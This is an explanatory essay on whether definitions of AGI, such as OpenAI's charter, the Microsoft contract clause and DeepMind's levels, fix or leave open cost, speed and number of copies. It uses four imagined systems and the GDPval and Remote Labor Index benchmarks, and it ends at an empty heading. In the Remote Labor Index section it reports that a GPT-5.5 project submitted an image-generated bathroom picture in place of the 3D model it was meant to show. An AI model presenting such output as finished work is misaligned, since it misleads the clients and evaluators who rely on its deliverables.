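# How definitions of AGI and transformative AI treat speed, cost and number of copies

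## The three quantities a definition of AGI can leave open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, though the exact threshold depends on the definition. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that tests AI models, gives the usual definition as a hypothetical system at or above human level on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR itself uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to be able to take over nearly all non-physical work, do it as well as an expert, and complete complicated projects that last for months. Transformative AI, a related term, is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of its capabilities.

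AGI has no settled definition. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) tabulated nineteen accounts of AGI and related ideas, the oldest from 1976, and argued that the term's popularity hides how far researchers disagree about it. One entry, a test named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. As worded there, the test leaves speed, cost and number of copies open. A robot would pass even if it took a week to make the coffee, used $10,000 worth of computing, or needed so much computing that all the chips in the world could run only one copy.

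The coffee test is a milestone definition, a stated condition for judging whether and when AI has reached a given level. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, distinguishes four reasons people want such definitions. A definition can settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived, on which a contract or regulation may depend. It can give people a common vocabulary, or give forecasters an event to date. It can also trigger protective measures early, in which case some false alarms are tolerable. Aguilera Briones adds that most definitions have hidden parameters. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The charter of the AI company OpenAI, which defines AGI by whether it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, also leaves cost and time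 unspecified.

The speed, cost and number of copies of an AI system cannot be assumed the way they can for a human worker. An employer who advertises for an accountant does not need to add that the accountant should be one person who works at roughly the same pace as other accountants and costs roughly as much.

### How a trained model differs from a worker

Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights. Whoever holds the weights can load them onto more chips and start another session, and each running session is a copy (or instance) of the model. An additional copy needs only the chips to run on, because the developer has already paid for the training, whereas every new accountant has to be educated individually.

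The operator also chooses how fast a copy runs, and sellers already offer that choice to customers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists the Claude Opus 5.5 model at $20 per million tokens of output, where a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word on average. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers the same model at up to 2.5 times the speed for $40, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". For customers who can wait up to 24 hours, Anthropic's *Batch processing* halves the standard price to $10, though most batches finish within an hour. A single batch can hold 100,000 requests, each of which the system handles separately.

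Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a task, as opposed to the cost of training it. The usual unit for comparing it with a wage is the human-equivalent hour, the amount of AI work that replaces one hour of work by a skilled person. According to *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the 2025 model GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, a human-equivalent hour on those tasks cost between $1 and $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an hour of a software engineer's work.

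Wall-clock speed is the real time that passes between giving a system a task and getting the finished result. It is easy to confuse with the rate at which a model produces tokens. At 100 tokens per second, the GPT-5 tasks would take from 17 minutes to nearly three hours, depending on how many tokens the model needed, and longer if it had to wait for a program to run or a person to reply.

The number of copies is how many sessions can run at the same time. More copies help when the work can be split into independent parts. A hundred copies can read a hundred contracts at once, but they can do little to speed up a proof in which every step depends on the one before, so more copies cannot always make up for low speed.

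### How computing power links the three

Suppose a fleet of chips supplies C operations per second, and one copy working at human speed needs r operations per second. The fleet can then run about

C / r copies.

If the operator runs each copy s times faster, each one uses s times as much computing power, and the number falls to about

C / (r × s).

Now let p be the price of renting one operation per second for an hour. A human-equivalent hour costs about

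r × p.

The speed s does not appear in the last line because it does not affect the cost. A copy running at ten times human speed uses ten times the computing power but finishes in a tenth of the time.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second under ideal conditions, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, prices it at $2 an hour. With a thousand of these chips, C is 10^18. If r is 10^15, the fleet can run a thousand copies at human speed or a hundred copies at ten times human speed. Either way, it produces a thousand human-equivalent hours of work every hour, at $2 each. A thousand human-speed copies running day and night do the work of about three thousand employees, since each copy covers three eight-hour shifts.

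The hard part is estimating r, which varies with the task and falls when developers find ways to get the same work out of a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to about 100,000 workers when it based r on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and about 7 million when it counted tokens instead. C should include only the operations that the chips actually perform, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data. Erdil estimates that one efficient way of serving Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses about 17 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, which makes the real cost about six times what the chip's advertised speed would suggest.

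More fundamentally, the relation is approximate because of how chips run a model. To produce each token, they have to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users' requests together. Large groups of requests therefore make each token cheaper. To give each user more speed, an operator makes the groups smaller and spreads the model over more chips, which then lose time exchanging partial results. Erdil shows that past a certain number of chips, adding more slows every token, so spending more on chips cannot raise the speed beyond a limit. For Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, Erdil estimates an economical speed of 107 tokens per second and a maximum of 189. The maximum depends on the hardware; Groq's chips, for example, have far faster memory and generally ran two to three times as fast as the quickest service on Nvidia chips.

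So fast copies are scarcer than C / (r × s) implies. The effect is large in a worked example from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In the example, a thousand imagined chips of the year 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Running each copy 30 times faster cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, rather than the 30 given by the simple relation, and total output drops to about a fifteenth. These figures are projections from assumed hardware, not measurements. The penalty looks smaller for modest increases in speed. Anthropic charges double for up to 2.5 times the speed, whereas under the simple relation a faster token should cost no more than a slow one. The relation is good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates, but it becomes less accurate as s grows.

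### Fixed, implied or left open

A definition fixes a quantity if it states a condition on that quantity. One invented example is "AGI is AI that can do any office job for less than the wage of the person who now does it," which fixes cost by making the wage an upper limit.

A definition implies a speed, cost or number of copies if a system would need it to meet the definition's other conditions. For example, "AGI is AI that can do any language job a professional can, including interpreting a live conversation" doesn't state a speed, but a system would have to work at about human speed to meet it, because an interpreter who needs an hour for each sentence is not interpreting a live conversation.

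A definition leaves a quantity open if its wording sets no requirement for it. For example, "AGI is AI that can solve any problem a professional can solve" leaves cost, speed and number of copies open. The writer may well have pictured AI that is cheap, fast and available in many copies, but the classification depends only on what the wording requires.

Fixing one quantity does not usually fix the others, even though they are arithmetically related. A ceiling on cost limits r × p, but the number of copies also depends on C, and so on how many chips exist and who controls them. A definition of AGI would have to mention the chip fleet to fix the number of copies.

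### Four test systems

Four imagined systems show how a definition treats each quantity. Each can do any cognitive task as well as a professional who earns $50 an hour. They differ only in cost, speed and number of copies, so if a definition includes one system and excludes another, the reason must be one of those three quantities. The figures are illustrative.

| System | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Time for one hour of professional work | Copies at once |
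|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | $5,000 | 1 hour | As many as money can buy |
| Slow | $5 | 50 hours | 1,000,000 |
| Scarce | $5 | 1 hour | At most 100 |
| Abundant | $5 | 3 minutes (20 times human speed) | 1,000,000 |

Costly might be a model that makes thousands of attempts at each task in parallel and keeps the best. An hour of its work costs $5,000, which buys 250 million tokens at $20 per million. A budget of $1 billion would buy 200,000 hours of its work, about what a hundred professionals do in a year. The same money would pay ten thousand professionals for a year.

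Slow takes 2,000 hours, or nearly twelve weeks of running day and night, to do a job that fills one professional's 40-hour week. Its owner may be unable to run fewer copies faster because of the speed ceiling. Erdil calculates a cost of $0.27 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B at 107 tokens per second. A system with the same economics that needed 19 million sequential tokens for each hour of professional work would take about 50 hours and cost about $5 to do that hour's work. Spending more could not double its speed, since the ceiling is 189 tokens per second.

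Scarce costs the same as Slow and works at human speed, but all its copies together can do the work of only a hundred professionals at a time. At $2 per chip-hour they would occupy only 250 H100 chips, so the cap must come from something other than the price of ordinary computing, perhaps a shortage of a special component or a licence that forbids more copies.

Each of Abundant's million copies finishes a 40-hour week of work in two hours, so together they do 20 million human-equivalent hours of work every hour. Running them all would cost $100 million an hour, the price of renting 50 million H100s. That many H100s would have roughly a hundred times the computing power that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had for running its models in 2025.

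All four systems can solve any problem a professional can solve, so all four are AGI under the definition that leaves out speed, cost and number of copies. Costly does not meet the definition about office jobs and wages, because it costs a hundred times the wage. Slow does not meet the one about live interpreting, because it needs 50 minutes for each minute of speech. Scarce meets all of the invented definitions. To exclude it, a definition would need a condition that a hundred copies could not meet, such as staffing every tax office in a large country at once.

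## OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 blog post by co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, keeps most of that wording but replaces "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems". The charter's wording is a little stricter, because an automated system may still need people to brief it and check its results, and their time costs money.

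Neither version mentions cost, speed or number of copies. But "outperform" is a comparison, and OpenAI did not specify what to compare. Depending on what the reader compares, all four test systems meet the definition, none do, or only Abundant does.

### Better, faster or cheaper

Each of the four test systems matches a professional in every field, so a comparison of quality gives them all the same result. If "humans" means professionals, none of the four is AGI, because they equal professionals but don't outperform them. All four are AGI if it means people in general, because a system that keeps accounts like an accountant and drafts contracts like a lawyer does both better than most people can. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. All four would meet that definition, but neither "as well as"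 nor "cognitive" is in the charter.

If "outperform" means doing more work per hour, the result depends on whether "systems" means one copy or the whole fleet. One copy of Abundant does 20 hours of professional work in an hour. One copy of Costly or Scarce works at the same speed as a professional, and one copy of Slow takes 50 times as long. Any of these fleets does more work than one person, though, since Slow's million copies together do 20,000 hours of professional work every hour and even Scarce's do 100.

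Comparing a fleet with one person seems too easy, so we could instead compare it with everyone who does the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, covers 44 mostly digital US occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. At $50 an hour, that is 60 billion hours of work a year, or nearly 7 million for every hour that passes. Abundant could do all of it almost three times over. Slow could do about 0.3 percent, and Scarce about one hour in 70,000. Costly has no limit on copies, but doing all the work would cost $300 trillion a year, well above the output of the world economy.

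Brockman and Sutskever seem to have had many AI systems in mind. They likened AGI to a "hyper-effective company" and imagined a network of AI doctors open to everyone at very low cost. But they offered these as illustrations of what AGI could bring, and did not include low cost or wide availability in the definition.

If "outperform" means doing more work per dollar, Costly fails, because an hour of its work costs $5,000 and a professional's costs $50. The other three, including Scarce, pass because they cost a tenth of the professional's wage. The phrase "economically valuable" doesn't require this reading, since it describes the work, and an audit is valuable however much the auditor charges. One could still argue that the charter requires it, because nobody gains from spending $5,000 on work worth $50. Some surveys of AI researchers make the cost condition explicit by including "more cheaply"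 in their definitions.

| What "outperform" compares | Costly | Slow | Scarce | Abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, against people in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quality, against professionals | No | No | No | No |
| Output per hour, one copy against one professional | No (equal) | No | No (equal) | Yes |
| Output per hour, all copies against one professional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
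| Output per hour, all copies against the 44 occupations | Only for $300 trillion a year | No | No | Yes |
| Output per dollar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI also did not specify how to count "most" work. All four systems do only cognitive tasks, so none qualifies if physical work makes up more than half the total. The choice of measure matters most for Slow, which cannot hold a conversation or meet a same-day deadline. Suppose urgent work makes up 60 percent of tasks but earns 40 percent of wages. Slow could then do most work measured by wages, but not by number of tasks. It would do even worse if whole jobs were counted, since one urgent task a day is enough to keep a person in the job.

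Wages are also an awkward measure because they change once AI arrives. If Abundant cuts the price of bookkeeping by 90%, bookkeeping becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work just because a machine can do it. A measure based on wages therefore needs to use wages from a fixed base year.

As worded, the charter's definition doesn't specify cost or number of copies. It implies a speed requirement only if urgent work makes up at least half of all economically valuable work, however one counts it.

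### The promise to assist a rival

The definition matters within the charter because OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it made this promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

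Suppose a rival will probably have Costly in two years and will need another five to bring its price below a professional's wage. The promise applies today if AGI means work of professional quality, but if it means more work per dollar than a professional, OpenAI can keep competing for five more years. The earlier date better fits the promise's stated purpose, because companies would otherwise spend those five years racing to cut the price of a system that one of them already has or nearly has. Someone who thinks early AGI will be too expensive to matter might prefer the later date.

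The charter doesn't say who settles the question. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, so it would have plenty of discretion even if the charter defined AGI precisely.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI since 2019, had more reason to want a precise definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Only OpenAI's board could declare that this had happened, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself.

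In December 2024, The Information reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on how this fitted with the rest of the contract. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a definition much like the charter's, with the $100 billion as an additional condition. TechRepublic describes the board's declaration and a profit threshold as two separate triggers. If they were separate, a product that made enough money could have ended Microsoft's rights even if it was worse than humans at most work.

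Under a profit test, cost, speed and number of copies matter only through their effect on profit. Suppose each test system charges $25 per human-equivalent hour, half the professional's wage, and sells every hour it can supply.

- Costly loses $4,975 on every hour it sells.
- Slow earns $20 on each of 20,000 hours of work every hour, or $3.5 billion a year. It needs more than 28 years to reach $100 billion.
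- Scarce earns $17.5 million a year and needs about 5,700 years.
- Abundant earns $400 million an hour and gets there in ten and a half days, if anyone wants 5 billion hours of work that quickly.

So the profit test separates systems that the charter's wording treats alike, but for reasons that may have little to do with the technology. If a competitor offered an identical system at cost, Abundant would earn nothing and would no longer count as AGI. The quoted phrase also has no deadline, so it is unclear whether Slow has the ability to generate $100 billion. The threshold was remote in any case, because OpenAI was making losses and, according to The Decoder, did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

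In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune reports that Microsoft had worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end once the panel verified AGI, and AGI would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI.

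OpenAI's announcement did not give the panel a definition to apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. Had OpenAI presented the panel with Costly, the experts might have had to decide for themselves whether work at $5,000 an hour counted, with the whole revenue share depending on their answer.

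On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue share would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. In its place are fixed dates and a cap, which a court can interpret without a theory of intelligence.

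### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman, by then the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that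 everyone would recognise. He now thought that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further and said that AGI had arrived. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, examined both men's remarks in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

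Brockman could have used the charter's definition, but it is ambiguous about whether "outperform" refers to quality or to output per hour. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies adopted it, tried Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but did them faster. He told Musser this as a reason for doubt in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. It is a reason for doubt if the charter refers to quality, but if it refers to output per hour, Goertzel's experience is evidence in Astra's favour, at least for the tasks he gave it.

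Measurements of economic work would have helped in applying the charter's definition to GPT-6 Astra, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of such work was missing from the launch.

### GDPval: expert work with and without review

GDPval is OpenAI's attempt to measure how well AI does economically valuable work. Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those with at least 60 percent digital tasks. This method uses wages to measure what the charter calls economically valuable work, and it leaves out physical work.

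Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled results from a model and a human. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, at least as good as the human's in 47.6 percent of cases. By February 2026 the top score had risen to 74 percent, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to a review for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

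These scores measure only quality, so all four test systems would score equally well. But Patwardhan and colleagues also compared speed and cost, and those results depend heavily on whether the time and cost of human review are included.

Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361 at median wages. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, or about four and a half minutes and 76 cents per task. According to OpenAI's public summary, its models were about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The Decoder noted that these figures include only the model's running time and the price of using it.

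Somebody still has to check the result. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess one, at a cost of $86, and GPT-5's work beat the human's in only 39 percent of cases. Suppose an expert asks GPT-5 for one attempt, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the attempt isn't good enough. The expected time in minutes is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360.

That is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI, and 1.18 times cheaper by the same calculation. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the figures improve to 1.39 and 1.63. The older GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than GPT-5, at 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper than an expert. But its work won only 12.5 percent of the time, so an expert who tried it once would have finished later than one who didn't use it.

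A better model alone would not restore the 90-fold advantage. If GPT-5's work were good enough every time, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking it, and the whole process would be about 3.6 times faster and 4.2 times cheaper than unaided work. Larger gains require less checking. "Highly autonomous" therefore matters in practice, because people can get the full speed and price advantage from a system they trust without review.

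The calculation is biased against the models in some respects. Human work also needs checking and sometimes redoing, which Patwardhan and colleagues did not count. They also assumed that reviewing a second attempt takes as long as reviewing the first. On the other hand, they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as wrong diagnoses, and these mistakes made up roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's failures. The tasks also came with all the necessary information. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length and left it to work out the context.

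GDPval gives no information about how many copies of a model could run. The costs it reports are what OpenAI billed for individual requests, and they would be the same whether OpenAI had enough chips to do all the work in the 44 occupations it covers or only a thousandth of it.

### The Remote Labor Index: completed projects and money saved

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates AI on whole freelance jobs instead of tasks written for a test. Its 240 projects, which include animations, floor plans and video games, came mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median time a freelancer spent on a project was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Three evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects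 on which the AI did at least as well as the human.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, published an update titled *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It reports rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

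The evaluators relaxed the time limit over this period. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project. The Center for AI Safety later allowed 24 hours and set a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Extra time alone probably explains little of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent after the evaluators had extended the limit and installed more software.

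Even so, limits like these impose speed and cost requirements that the automation rate does not show. A $50 budget would buy 36 seconds of work from Costly, and Slow would get through 29 minutes' worth in 24 hours. A copy of Abundant could do ten hours' worth for $50, but the median project needs more than that, so Abundant would fail more than half of the projects despite being as good as a professional at everything. With $150, it would complete more than half. The Center for AI Safety chose its budgets so that agents would seldom run out, and had not yet studied how scores change with spending.

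Mazeika and colleagues also measured results in money. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2 percent. Its score was therefore about twice as high by number of projects as by dollar value. The word "most" in OpenAI's charter is ambiguous in the same way, because it could refer to the number of jobs or to their dollar value.

Their separate measure of cost savings, which they call autoflation, is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing all 240 projects. For each project, they take the cheapest acceptable option, whether that is the freelancer or an AI agent. If no agent succeeds, the freelancer's price stands. Then

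autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest options) / (total cost using only freelancers).

With no limits on time or budget, Costly would have an automation rate of 100 percent but an autoflation of about zero, because the freelancers would nearly always be cheaper. Slow, Scarce and Abundant would each cut the total cost by about three quarters. Autoflation therefore reflects cost but not speed or number of copies. In October 2025 it was close to zero, because even if Manus had worked for free, it could have saved at most the 1.2 percent of the total that its completed projects were worth.

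The formula also favors AI because it assumes that the client knows in advance which projects an agent will complete. A real client would pay for the failures too. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 per project for a freelancer. At a 40 percent success rate, the same spending would come to $375 per success. These figures are upper limits on the agent's cost, because many attempts cost less than the full budget, but they leave out the client's time.

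Checking took the evaluators an average of 11 minutes per project, compared with 109 minutes in GDPval, but they had a freelancer's finished version to compare with, which an ordinary client would not have. The client also could not safely leave the checking to another AI. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show.

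## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its 2026 cognitive framework

Google DeepMind compares AI with people by ability, whether or not the work earns money. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023; published at a machine-learning conference in 2024) replaced the usual single threshold with a scale. It raised two objections to the economic criterion in OpenAI's charter definition: some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and a system creates economic value only once somebody deploys it.

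### Performance and generality

The scale has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. The chess computer Deep Blue has very high performance and almost no generality.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
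| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues declined to say what share of tasks counts as "most", but expected it to be very high and probably below 100 percent. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it was competent at short essays and simple coding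 but not at most other tasks.

"Levels of AGI" treats Competent AGI as the closest match for many earlier definitions, but it matches OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI. That would mean the charter requires AI as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults. The four test systems only equal a professional, so they would fall well short of that standard.

### Cost, speed and copies in the text

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition of AGI should

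1. describe capabilities, not processes, meaning what a system can accomplish and not how it does so;
2. cover both generality and performance;
3. require cognitive and metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones;
4. concern potential, not deployment;
5. rely on tests that resemble real tasks people value, which they call ecological validity;
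6. describe a path with several stages instead of one endpoint.

Neither the principles nor the levels set a condition on cost, speed or number of copies. Morris and colleagues mentioned speed by name only when quoting the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They objected to comparing complexity, because it concerns processes, but did not comment on speed.

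Another account in their review, from DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, limits both money and time. He proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. If the AI had to pay its own running costs, Costly could afford only 20 hours of work. In three months, one copy of Slow would do about 43 hours' worth of work, roughly a working week, although the money would pay for more than 400 copies. Morris and colleagues matched Suleyman's proposal with Competent AGI, whose definition sets no budget or deadline.

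### Systems too expensive or too slow to deploy

The principle "Capabilities, not processes" makes cost irrelevant. If a system such as Costly works by making thousands of attempts, the attempts and their cost are part of the process. Speed is harder to classify as process or capability, because interpreting a live conversation is a capability that Slow lacks.

"Potential, not deployment" means that a system is AGI once it has shown that it can do the required tasks at the required standard, even if nobody ever puts it to work. Morris and colleagues wanted to keep legal, social, ethical and safety obstacles out of the definition. They did not list price among these obstacles, and one could argue that it is a different kind, since Costly is expensive because of how much computing it needs, which is a technical fact about the system rather than an outside restriction like a law. But they did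 write that a demonstration "should be sufficient", and people can often afford to demonstrate a system that they could not afford to use every day.

Costly, Slow, Scarce and Abundant would all pass if the demonstration consisted of the 220 GDPval tasks that experts graded, which would take professionals about 1,500 hours. Costly could do them for about $7.5 million, a modest sum for a large AI company. Slow would need two weeks, working on all the tasks at once. Scarce would finish in about 20 hours, and Abundant in 20 minutes.

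The principle of ecological validity, however, gives test designers a reason to consider cost and speed. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users struggle to write good prompts for it. They concluded that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance rather than idealised performance. To follow this principle, a test designer could set budgets and deadlines, as the Center for AI Safety did for the Remote Labor Index, but *Levels of AGI* does not require this.

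"Levels of AGI" seems to assume in its discussion of risk that AI will be cheap. It predicts that Expert AGI will displace workers as machines become able to substitute for human labour in more industries. A version of Costly that performed at the 90th percentile would be Expert AGI, but at $5,000 an hour it would displace hardly any workers.

### Whether a percentile assumes equal time

A percentile ranks a system among people doing the same task, but Morris and colleagues did not specify how long the system or the people may take. Suppose Slow and a professional both get a task that takes the professional an hour. If both must stop after an hour, Slow has done only as much as the professional does in 72 seconds, and it ranks near the bottom. If Slow may take 50 hours, it matches the professional. Giving the professional 50 hours too would change the ranking again, because people usually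 do better work when they have more time.

Under a shared one-hour deadline, Abundant can do 20 hours' worth of work, enough for several drafts and a careful check, so it might rank well above the 50th percentile.

The examples in the table follow no single rule about time. Competitive chess has clocks, so a rating for Deep Blue based on its matches already reflects a time limit. AlphaFold counts as Superhuman because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists, and Morris and colleagues did not compare how long each takes. The most natural reading is probably that time counts only for tasks that normally have a deadline. Morris and colleagues similarly left open whether people in the comparison may use software, including AI, and thought the answer might depend on the task.

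### Ten faculties and a human baseline

*Levels of AGI* did not include a benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes how one might work. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

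To evaluate an AI, testers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Finally, they draw up a cognitive profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. For example, a system might beat the median person on all ten faculties, or have excellent memory and poor social cognition.

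Many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In a blog post, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to build them.

The 2026 framework compares systems with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a broader group than the adults with the relevant skill used in *Levels of AGI*. This makes a high percentile easier to reach on specialist tasks, because most people in the sample can't draft a contract or read an X-ray. Burnell and colleagues do not name a percentile at which a system becomes AGI. They say only that a system behind humans on any of the ten faculties would lack the generality of human intelligence, and that even a score at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny.

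Burnell and colleagues say people and AI should do the tasks "under the same conditions", including the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They don't list time limits. One could argue that "the same conditions" includes them, since an exam would be unfair if one candidate had 50 times as long. But they also want testers to measure response speed, and that measurement is most informative when a system can take as long as it needs.

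### Response speed outside the profile

Burnell and colleagues accept that a system can answer correctly but too slowly. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard quickly, and a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They regard processing speed as partly cognitive, because it depends on a system's strategies and on how well it connects a problem to what it knows. They left it out of the ten faculties because it also depends on hardware and network connections, but they call it a key performance metric that testers should measure "across the cognitive space". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by contrast, gives speed a tenth of the total score.

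The framework's point about hardware is reasonable, since it would be odd if moving the same weights to faster chips made a model more intelligent. But hardware affects the other scores too. An operator with more chips can let a model reason for longer or make more attempts, and either may improve its answers. If dependence on hardware is a reason to leave speed out, it is also a reason to report how much computing went into each of the ten scores.

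Some tests still depend on timing, even though the profile leaves out speed. The full list of abilities includes controlling a body and noticing sudden changes that call for a response. A tester can play a recording to Slow and wait for the answer, but that won't work for a live conversation.

Cost gets less attention than speed. Burnell and colleagues include speed, but not cost, among four further things to evaluate. The other three are creativity, performance in actual deployment, and propensities such as willingness to take risks. They refer readers to tests of real work, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, for predictions of economic impact.

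### Whole systems and the count of copies

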